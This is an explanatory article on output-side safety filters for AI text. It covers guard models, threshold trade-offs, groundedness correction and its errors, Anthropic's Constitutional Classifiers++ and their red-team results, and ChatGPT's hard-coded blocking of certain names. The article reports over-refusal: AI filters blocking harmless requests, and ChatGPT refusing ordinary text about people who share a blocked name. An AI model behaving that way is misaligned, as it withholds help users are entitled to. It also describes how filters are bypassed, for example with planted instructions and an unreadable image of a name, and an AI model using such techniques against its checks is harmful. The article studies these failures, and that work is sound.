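# Output-side safety filters for AI text: how they catch harmful or unsupported content, and how automatic correction adds new errors

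## What is an output-side filter, and what can it do with a bad answer?

An output-side filter is software that checks an AI model's answer while or after the model writes it, and before the user relies on it. Some filters look for harmful content, such as somebody's private address or instructions for making a weapon. Others look for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that no available source supports. A filter that finds a fault can withhold the answer, mark it, cut part of it, or rewrite the faulty words. Unlike withholding the answer, rewriting may introduce new errors.

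Engineers often call these filters guardrails. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, define output guardrails as filtering that inspects text after generation and blocks harmful, biased or leaked content. Several commercial and open-source filters now also edit the text, which this definition doesn't cover.

### From the model to the user

Suppose a resident asks a town hall's AI assistant how long she has to appeal a parking fine. Several steps shape the reply before the output-side filter examines it. Training has made the model more likely to give some answers and to refuse others. The town's developers have added standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. An input check has read her question and let it through. In many systems, a search step then fetches relevant documents, here the parking rules, and adds them to what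 the model reads, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then writes its answer, and the output-side filter examines it before it reaches the resident.

An output-side filter is nicknamed the "last line of defence" because it checks the model's text even when an attack has got past earlier protections. An attacker may persuade a model to ignore its training, or hide instructions in a web page that the search step fetches, but the resulting text must still pass the filter. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents (models that act through software tools), makes the output check the final enforcement point before the user, where it may stop a bad response even after an attack has influenced the agent.

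How much an output-side filter has left to catch depends on the earlier checks. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) counts how many prompts are blocked at the input, refused by the model, blocked at the output, or answered. With no outside check, the model under test answered 527 of 720 prompts from two collections of harmful requests. When a classifier called Jev screened the prompts, the model answered only 17, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 to 27 out of 250. An output-side filter would examine those 17 answers, though not all of them are necessarily harmful, since a model can respond harmlessly to a harmful request. The study's selective design ran a second Jev check on an answer only if the prompt had received an intermediate harm score. This requires fewer checks than screening every answer, but it misses any harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent.

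Safeguards can be separate from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company sells one underlying model as two products. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

*PLLuM* (2025) describes a complete filter, called Guard, for a family of Polish language models. Guard runs as a server between the application and the model, and it uses the same interface as OpenAI's models, so existing applications can connect to it without new code. It first replaces names, addresses and identity numbers with placeholders, then runs the text through keyword lists and trained classifiers. If the answer breaks a rule, Guard can send the model an internal "repair prompt" with instructions to revise or remove the offending passage. It checks the revision before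 delivering it.

### Harm and support are different questions

Harm filtering determines whether a text should appear at all. The component that makes this judgement is called the checker, and a checker that is a model trained to classify prompts or answers as harmful or harmless is called a guard model. Support checking determines whether a source backs each claim in an answer. The checker compares the answer with a source text, called the grounding document, and often works on atomic claims, which are single checkable statements split out of a longer answer. For example, "You have 14 days to appeal, free of charge, at the Mill Street office" contains three atomic claims.

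A check for harmful content and a check for unsupported content can easily give different results for the same answer. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous even if every line matches a chemistry textbook. A toxicity classifier isn't designed to catch a wrong appeal deadline, because the error isn't offensive.

Harmful and unsupported content also call for different remedies. The recipe is harmful because of what a reader could do with it, and making it more accurate would make it worse. There is usually no corrected version to offer, so the filter blocks it. For an unsupported claim, the grounding document often contains the words that should replace it. In *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, katelynrothney (2024) reported that customers who already had a detector for unsupported text wanted to know what they could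 do with its findings "besides blocking". The post gives two reasons for rewriting: most outputs with unsupported content also contain supported content, and cutting text out can leave the rest incoherent.

The split has exceptions. A harm filter can replace a telephone number or a swear word and leave a usable answer. The choice depends on whether an acceptable version of the text exists. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) turns this into an instruction for AI agents when a guardrail flags an action they propose. The agent should refuse if the user's request is itself harmful or if no revision could make the action safe. If the fault can be fixed, such as a wrong tool or an unsafe setting, the agent should propose a new action, which the guardrail then checks again.

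### The possible actions

Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* is part of the manual for the open-source toolkit that PLLuM's Guard is built on. It shows what a toxic-language check does with the example answer "damn you!" under different settings. The log-only setting returns the text unchanged. "Refrain" returns nothing. "Reask" sends the model an error message that names the forbidden words and asks it to try again. "Fix" removes the bad word and returns "you!", which is no longer offensive but has no meaning.

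Other products offer similar options under other names. Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company whose guardrails run on an Amazon service, lets customers choose, separately for inputs and outputs, whether to log or block a match. The table lists the main options from least to most intrusive.

| Action | What the user receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The answer as the model wrote it | The appeal deadline matches the parking rules, and the resident reads it unchanged |
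| Flag | The same answer, with a log entry or a visible mark | Redpanda's "None" setting records the match and does not intervene |
| Block | A fixed message | Redpanda's "Block" setting returns a message that the customer has configured |
| Delete a sentence | The rest of the answer | One Guardrails AI validator removes sentences that it estimates to be hallucinated |
| Rewrite | An edited answer | Another Guardrails AI validator puts placeholders where a name and an email address stood |
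| Regenerate | A fresh attempt by the same model | The "reask" setting, with a limit on the number of retries |
| Hand over | An answer from another model or a person | A bank's assistant passes a disputed charge to a member of staff |

A filter has fewer options when a chatbot streams its answer, as many do, showing each piece as the model produces it. As *PLLuM* explains, Guard then holds back each sentence until it is complete, checks it, and releases it if it passes. Guard cannot repair a sentence that the user has already read, so its developers turned off automatic correction for streaming. At the first violation, Guard cuts the answer short and shows a refusal. A developer who wants automatic correction must make users wait for the whole answer or build an application that can remove text already on the screen.

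Handing the query to another model has become a prominent option. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, queries on some topics went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists the topics as certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The query triggers the switch, so this is at least partly an input check, but an output-side filter can switch models in the same way. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It later retrained its biology classifier and said that many fewer harmless biology requests would trigger it. A user whose harmless question is caught still gets an answer from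 the weaker model, so a mistaken switch hurts the user less than a mistaken refusal would.

### Counting the filter's mistakes

A filter can make two kinds of mistakes. It can flag acceptable content, which is a false alarm, or let bad content through, which is a miss. For example, if 10 of 100 answers are bad and a hypothetical filter flags 12, at least two of those flags are false alarms.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
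|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Acceptable answer | 4 (false alarms) | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of answers that are bad before filtering, here 10%. Recall is the share of bad answers that the filter flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad, here 8 of 12, or 67%.

Either kind of mistake is easy to eliminate by itself. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) calls a guard "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output, "permissive" if it passes every permitted one, and "exact" if it does both. A guard that blocks everything is therefore sound, and one that passes everything is permissive. Working filters fall somewhere between these extremes, and where the checker gives a score, the operator chooses how strict the filter is by setting a threshold. Chen and colleagues ask developers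 to report that threshold because a stricter one resists attacks better but causes more false alarms and refusals.

Precision also depends on the base rate, so published figures are easy to misread. PLLuM's harmful-content classifier had a precision of 91% and a recall of 94% on a test set of 3,461 unsafe texts and 3,441 neutral ones. About half the texts were unsafe, so these figures imply that it flagged about 9% of the neutral ones. If the same error rates held for 10,000 answers of which only 100 were harmful, the classifier would catch about 94 of the harmful answers and also flag roughly 890 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. A filter that only logs its flags would create extra work for whoever reads the log, but one that edits every flagged answer would edit about nine harmless answers for every harmful one.

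### Grounded is not the same as true

A support checker measures groundedness, the agreement between an answer and its grounding document. Microsoft describes content as ungrounded when a model has changed the data it was given or added information that the data does not contain. This definition covers only whether the answer matches the data, not whether it is true.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the manual for the company's support checker, includes an example in which a model summarises internal documents and writes "Our latest product is SuperWidget v2.1." The grounding document gives the version as v2.2. The checker marks the version number as ungrounded, and the correction feature changes v2.1 to v2.2. If the document is right, the change spares the user an error.

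But suppose the document is wrong, perhaps because someone wrote it before a launch that the company then cancelled, and v2.1 is still the latest product. The software finds the same mismatch and makes the same edit, but this time it replaces a true sentence with a false one. Nothing in the two texts distinguishes this case from the earlier one. The false sentence would pass a second check against the same document, and a dashboard of groundedness scores would show an improvement.

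A source can also mislead without containing an error. In another of the manual's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the grounding document reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer, "The interest rate is 4.5%," omits the date, so a customer who reads it two years later can't tell from it that the figure is old.

An ungrounded claim can also be true. For example, the town's assistant might add that the appeals office closes on public holidays. If the parking rules do not mention holidays, that claim is ungrounded, but it may well be true.

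Microsoft advises customers to keep their grounding sources accurate and up to date, and to take version numbers from release notes or official product documentation. This is sound advice, but it means the accuracy of the result depends on whoever maintains those documents. When the correction feature appeared, The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* described it as improving alignment with the underlying documents without guaranteeing perfection.

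An editing layer can therefore do harm while working as designed, and it can do more when its checker or its rewriter (the component that edits what the checker flags) makes a mistake. If 10 of 100 claims are false, and the layer repairs 6 of those but makes 7 of the 90 true ones false, users receive 11 false claims instead of 10, even though the layer's log lists 13 corrections. The result depends on the share of claims that are false to begin with (the base rate), the share of false claims the layer fixes (its correction rate) and the share of true claims it makes false (its corruption rate). The layer is worth having if it removes more errors than it adds, but the log doesn't show whether it does.

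## How do filters recognise harmful output, and how often are they wrong?

A filter needs a checker to find bad answers before it can block or edit them, and for harmful content the checker is usually a guard model. Its developers write a policy, turn the policy into examples and train the model on them. The operator then picks the score at which the filter acts. Mistakes can enter at any of these steps, including the first, when the policy doesn't match what the operator considers harmful.

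### From a written policy to a verdict

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of freely available guard models from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The models' policy lists eight kinds of harmful answer, including instructions for violence, encouragement of self-harm, leaked personal details and copyright violations. An answer breaks the policy only if it gives harmful information or advice, whereas a prompt can break it just by raising a harmful topic.

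The team gathered more than 1.19 million prompts and answers as training examples. People had labelled some of them, and language models generated others. Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team used models without that training to produce them. It also added harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. A guard model trained on "How to make a bomb" as a harmful prompt could learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign, so the harmless prompts include "How to make a cake".

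Several Qwen models labelled the remaining examples by vote. Their votes had an F1 score above 0.9 when compared with a sample that people had labelled. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which reaches 1 (or 100, on a percentage scale) only if both are perfect. The guard model therefore learned from mostly correct labels, but also some of the older models' mistakes.

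Qwen3Guard receives the policy, the conversation and the answer, and returns "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". To find controversial training examples, its developers trained a stricter and a more lenient model on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then marked the texts on which the two disagreed. An operator can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe.

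Which mode scores better depends on the test set. On a public set of test prompts called Aegis, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On a test set from OpenAI, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The two sets define harm differently, so a guard model that fits one loses points on the other. Part of any published error rate is therefore disagreement about policy. The Qwen team found less of this disagreement in test sets of answers than in those of prompts, which makes published figures for output-side filters somewhat easier to trust.

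### Moving the threshold

Other checkers return a number. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), language models rated AI agents' proposed actions from 0 to 100 for the risk of breaking a safety or privacy policy. The filter blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. The same method works for written answers.

Ray sets the threshold from the scores of n known violations. If the operator will accept missing at most a share δ of violations, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1) × δ, rounded down. With 19 known violations and a limit of 10%, k is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. A new violation of the same sort has at most a 10% chance of scoring below it. With 15 known violations and a limit of 5%, k rounds down to 0. No score in the sample is then low enough to serve as the threshold, so the filter can meet the limit only by blocking everything.

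The table shows Ray's results for two checkers, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 60 hand-made agent actions. The results are averages over 400 random splits of the data. False blocks are false alarms that lead to a block, shown as a share of acceptable actions.

| Highest miss rate allowed | 3B checker: misses | 3B checker: false blocks | 7B checker: misses | 7B checker: false blocks |
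|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 58% | 6.4% | 3% |
| 20% | 11.8% | 15% | 10.0% | 3% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 9% | 11.0% | 3% |

Allowing the smaller checker to miss roughly twice as many bad actions cuts its false blocks from 58% to 9%. The larger checker separates good actions from bad ones so well that it blocks few good ones at almost the same miss rate. However, this test was easy. On a larger set of 132 instructions, with misses limited to 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the acceptable instructions.

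Adjusting a filter's threshold can reduce missed harmful output only by increasing false blocks, and vice versa. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, to show that for any given information and miss rate there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks. No rule or combination of checkers can get below this limit using the same information. More information, such as the conversation that led to an answer, can lower it.

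### Constitutional Classifiers++

Whether a response is harmful depends on both the question and the answer. "Use twice as much and leave it overnight" could be advice about bread dough or about something dangerous, depending on the question. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, studied models that read both images and text. They found that filters which judge only the prompt block many requests that the model would have handled safely, for example by refusing or adding a legal warning. Their own filter predicts from the model's internal state whether the answer will be harmful. They report that it matches the safety of existing filters with far fewer false blocks.

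Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), judged prompts and answers separately. The company trained it on synthetic examples generated from a written policy, or "constitution". In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the system to be harder to defeat and cheaper to run. Their tests cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

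The rebuilt system uses a filter called an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with its conversation. It checks the prompt, then repeatedly checks the answer against that prompt as the answer is generated. Anthropic tested it by offering rewards to red-teamers, people who try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but the older rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, so the measured improvement is based on very few cases. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older design.

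To reduce the computation required, Cunningham and colleagues put a lightweight classifier in front of the accurate one. The first classifier screens every exchange and passes on only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic in this version. Its false alarms use some extra computation but don't block anyone, so it can use a low threshold. This arrangement, called a cascade, cut computation 5.4-fold compared with the exchange classifier alone, although much of the saving came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model. OpenAI also uses two stages, and its first stage for biology only determines whether the content is about biology.

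The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion.

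Two features of the training guard against false alarms. The probe's score is an average over 16 neighbouring tokens, so a single odd word is unlikely to trigger an alarm. The training also puts most weight on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. This heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless answer, but still lets the probe rate the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

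On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe alone did almost as well as a guard model built from Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the guard model. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the guard model's.

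### What the headline figures measure

Cunningham and colleagues compare the versions on computation, vulnerabilities and refusals. They call an attack a serious vulnerability if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. An answer counts as detailed if it meets at least half as many scoring criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computation (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
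|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 0.05% refusal rate is the share of queries the system flagged in a "shadow deployment", in which it scored real traffic without acting on it. The deployment covered queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of all queries.

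Even so, most of the flags could be wrong. If one query in 100,000 were an attempt to get help with weapons, a system that caught every attempt and flagged 0.05% of traffic would be wrong about 49 flags in 50. The average flag rate also covers many conversations that have nothing to do with chemistry or biology, so a biologist could meet false blocks far more often than the average user.

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the earlier system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. This figure is usually quoted for the earlier system, but it isn't comparable with the final system's 0.05%, which is the share of production queries refused. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. By that measure, the final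 system refuses about a third fewer queries than the older design, a much smaller drop than the one from 0.38% to 0.05%. The final system refuses slightly more queries than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade.

The 40-fold saving in computation is relative to the exchange classifier, the most computationally demanding version. The saving is about 29-fold compared with the older design. Neither figure measures the safeguard's accuracy.

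Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability but no method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. This shows that the system is hard to defeat in one field, but not what share of ordinary harmful answers it would catch or how it would handle harassment or self-harm. Such a programme can also miss attacks that work. Participants also found no method that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and much effort.

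### Judging an unfinished answer

A filter on a streamed answer has to classify the text before the answer is complete. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a filter that cuts off a text about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". The next few words would have shown that the text was harmless.

Streaming also gives a filter more chances to be wrong. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a whole answer as unsafe in its tests if the filter raises an alarm at any point, as happens in actual use. If a filter had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm at each token, and these chances were independent, it would wrongly stop about 5% of harmless 500-token answers. This is only a rough estimate, because real errors on neighbouring tokens are related.

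Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that labels each token as it appears. To train it, the Qwen team had to find where each harmful answer becomes harmful. The team cut each answer off after every token and had several models continue from there. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and another model judged the text so far to be unsafe, the team marked that token as the turning point. Without the second condition, a harmless opening could have been labelled harmful just because models tended to continue it with harmful text.

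The streaming version acts only when it flags two tokens in a row. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, its F1 scores average about two points lower than those of the version that reads finished answers. In 813 answers where people had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence, the filter's first flag fell in that sentence nearly 86% of the time.

The gap can be much wider than two points on harmless texts about sensitive subjects. Wang and colleagues tested filters on four collections of prompts that look dangerous but are safe. The table shows the average share that each filter wrongly blocked when guarding OpenAI's GPT-4o and when guarding DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons before it answers.

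| Filter | False blocks, GPT-4o | False blocks, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, prompt only | 26.21% | 22.07% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, prompt and finished answer | 17.09% | 15.68% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, streaming | 28.37% | 19.38% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming | 11.41% | 11.27% |
| FreoStream 0.6B, streaming | 7.20% | 9.37% |

The small Qwen3Guard models avoid many false blocks when they check the finished answer, but lose much or all of that benefit when they check it as it is being generated. FreoStream recovers the benefit by adding a second check. When its streaming filter flags a token, a second model predicts roughly how the answer will continue, reasons about the answer and its predicted continuation together, and classifies them as safe or unsafe. FreoStream blocks the answer only if both the filter and the second model classify it as unsafe. When Wang and colleagues removed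 the second check, the rate of false blocks on GPT-4o's answers rose from 7.20% to 28.71%. The second check runs while the answer continues, so it adds little delay, though a few more words may appear before it finishes.

These percentages are far higher than they would be in ordinary conversation, because researchers designed the test prompts to set off filters. They are more useful for rough comparisons between filters. In another comparison in the same paper, the 8B streaming model has a false-block rate of 16.73%. FreoStream still blocked 24% of the prompts in the hardest collection when it guarded DeepSeek-R1.

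### The same filter on different violations

A filter's accuracy in one area is a poor predictor of its accuracy in another. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model from Meta, on two small test sets. In the first, a set of 60 hand-made agent actions, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the acceptable actions. The second contained ordinary user requests and instructions that an attacker might plant in a web page or email for an AI agent to find. Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the attacker's instructions and 10% of the ordinary requests.

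The second set contains only 35 planted instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. One would expect a lower rate, though, because Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to recognise harmful content. A planted instruction, such as a request to transfer money, may contain nothing offensive and be harmful only because the user didn't ask for it.

Ray checked this in a separate experiment with 123 pairs of agent actions. The action and instruction were the same within each pair, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted source in the other. A 7-billion-parameter checker gave the untrusted version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter checker did so in only 15 and gave both versions the same score in the rest. A filter that isn't given the source of an instruction can't tell the two versions apart.

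The differences are just as wide for ordinary chatbot answers. In the Qwen team's tests, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 89.8 on one English set of answers and 45.2 on another. It scored 28.0 on the team's own Chinese set about politically sensitive topics, where the largest Qwen3Guard model scored about 90. The Qwen team developed Qwen3Guard and wrote the policy behind that set, so the comparison partly measures whether Llama Guard 3 follows a Chinese company's rules.

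A harm filter can miss almost all false content. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), Google's guard model ShieldGemma-27B flagged only 6% of English prompts that asked for misinformation.

### Languages, dialects and identity terms

ShieldGemma-27B did even worse on misinformation prompts in other languages. It flagged 3% in Urdu, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria.

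Other guard models also lose accuracy outside English. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares several on answers in many languages. WildGuard, an open guard model, has an F1 score of 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic. Meta's Llama Guard 4 drops from 66.4 to 46.8. The largest Qwen3Guard model, trained on examples in many languages, scores 78.4 in English and 77.2 in Arabic in strict mode. Training data in the right language seems to close most of the gap, although these figures come from Qwen3Guard's own developers.

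An F1 score doesn't show whether speakers of a language face more misses or more false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how a guard model can learn to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger, which raises the harm score of harmless text in Arabic or Hindi. HaloGuard's developers built their multilingual training data to remove this shortcut. ShieldGemma's results suggest more misses instead.

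A fair comparison therefore needs both error rates. *BabelSafe* (2026), a test of multilingual guard models, highlights low false-alarm rates only for models that catch at least half of the harmful texts. This threshold avoids highlighting models that raise few false alarms only because they flag almost nothing.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined 61 model configurations in 10 languages and found that attacks on 22 of them succeeded more often in English than in languages with little training data. The paper looked at the models' own refusals, without outside filters.

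Filters can treat dialects of the same language differently. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews earlier research on this. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. The training labels were partly responsible, because annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its probable dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias that year in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Today's guard models are much newer, but they also learn from human labels, and from labels produced by other models that were trained on human labels.

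Filters' errors on dialects can also distort safety research. *SalamahBench* (2026) compares the safety of Arabic language models by dialect and type of harm, using Qwen3Guard to classify texts. If Qwen3Guard misclassifies texts in a dialect, the benchmark's safety results will be wrong for models that write in it.

Names of groups can also mislead a classifier. If a word such as "gay" appears mostly in abusive training examples, the classifier may learn to treat the word itself as abuse. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested how far this explains errors in language models that detect hate speech. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group.

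Much of that difference came from the wording of the test sentences. When the researchers changed only the group named in a sentence, GLM's extra false alarms for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 7.8. False alarms about gay people came mostly from slurs that gay people have reclaimed and from words with a second, innocent meaning. But even when only the group changed, the models still missed hatred of some groups more often than the same hatred of others.

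Someone who uses a reclaimed slur among friends gets flagged whether the cause is the word or the group. Knowing that wording has an effect is still useful to developers, because more harmless examples of such wording might reduce the false alarms, though they would do little about the misses.

### False blocks in the strongest models

In 2026 Anthropic deliberately accepted many false blocks in its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5. The company describes a "safety margin" of some harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block along with the requests they are meant to stop. Anthropic made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models, which has the same effect as a stricter threshold.

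False positives affected biology users most. Anthropic wrote that it had expected many of them and had known they would frustrate legitimate users. It used strict safeguards anyway because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, and because the safeguards let it release the model to everyone else.

The retrained biology classifier followed in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%, while work that could also serve a weapons programme, such as virology and toxicology, stayed off limits. Anthropic says on its help pages that it is still working to reduce false positives.

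The 85% cut doesn't measure how many of the original blocks were mistakes. Some of the requests that now get through may be harmless ones that the old classifier misjudged, while others may carry a small risk that Anthropic has decided to accept. To tell them apart, people would have to judge a sample of blocked requests. They would need a similar sample of requests that got through to estimate how many harmful requests the classifier missed.

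## What is lost when a filter blocks or softens harmful text?

A false-block rate measures how often a filter stops acceptable text, but not how much users lose each time. That loss depends on what the filter does after it flags something. A refusal can discard a whole answer because of one phrase, while a rewrite can keep most of the answer but change its meaning.

### The names ChatGPT couldn't write

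In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. It did the same for the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. The subject of the conversation made no difference. ChatGPT even failed when a user asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That prompt doesn't contain the name, so the filter was probably reacting to what the model wrote.

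Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule that stops the output when a listed name appears. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which developers use to access its models, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT product and the underlying model could still write the names.

Ars Technica's reporters had first run into the filter in mid-2023, while writing about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had named Hood among those found guilty in a bribery case at a banknote printing company. According to Fortune (2023), his lawyers said he was the employee who had reported the bribes. Hood threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, which may be when it first blocked a name.

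The table shows what reporters found about the names in early December 2024.

| Name | Known history | ChatGPT's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | ChatGPT invented a bribery conviction, and he threatened to sue | Blocked |
| Jonathan Turley | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal, but he didn't sue | Blocked |
| Guido Scorza | Italian lawyer who tests data-protection rules on his own data | Blocked |
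| Jonathan Zittrain | Writes about AI regulation; no known complaint | Blocked |
| David Faber | No explanation reported | Blocked |
| David Mayer | A name that many people share | Blocked, then restored |
| Mark Walters | ChatGPT invented an embezzlement claim, and he sued | Not blocked |

The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) reports two explanations from OpenAI. The company first said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Later it said, "One of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", and a spokesman confirmed that the company had fixed the fault. The fix covered only David Mayer, and The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still triggered the error. OpenAI didn't answer Ars Technica's questions about those names.

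People disagree about whether anyone outside OpenAI knows the reason for those other blocks. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* accused the Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, of presenting speculation as knowledge. Edwards replied that the filter began with the Hood settlement. The evidence for Hood is good, and Turley's case fits the same pattern, but the motive for blocking Zittrain and Faber is a guess. OpenAI didn't simply block everyone who had sued, because Walters sued and wasn't blocked.

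The filter protected Hood from a false accusation by blocking every sentence that named him, including the true one that he had exposed the bribery. A filter that matches only a name also misses accusations that identify the person in another way, such as by his office. Both errors occur because the filter checks for the name, while the harm comes from the invented crime.

Blocking a name is most unfair to other people who share it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way to distinguish people with the same name. Attackers can also easily exploit a fixed rule. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that ChatGPT would stop when it read a picture of an equation with the name "David Mayer" in barely legible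 type. A website owner could similarly add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it.

### Text that disappears from the screen

Some users who asked "Who is David Mayer?" saw the start of an answer before ChatGPT deleted it and showed an error message instead. PLLuM's Guard avoids this by checking each sentence before showing it.

Removing text after it has been displayed protects less than withholding it, since the user may have already read or copied it. It also removes more than necessary, because if the filter flags a name in the fourth sentence, the first three disappear too, even if they were useful.

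A deletion also leaves users to guess the reason. 404 Media counted five threads about David Mayer on Reddit's conspiracy forum, many of them about David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. De Rothschild said he had never asked OpenAI to remove his name. Ordinary refusals can cause suspicion too, but these users had watched an apparently normal answer vanish. They couldn't tell whether it had been false, private or harmless, and OpenAI's first statement, about privacy, suggested there was something to hide.

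### Hiding a false statement or correcting it

Blocking Hood's name kept ChatGPT from repeating the accusation, but it didn't make the model more accurate about him. The Vienna privacy non-profit noyb argues that hiding errors in this way does not satisfy the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

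noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI with the Austrian regulator in April 2024, after ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI's answer, as quoted in noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), was that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research". By noyb's account, the company said it couldn't correct the date and could only block data on certain prompts.

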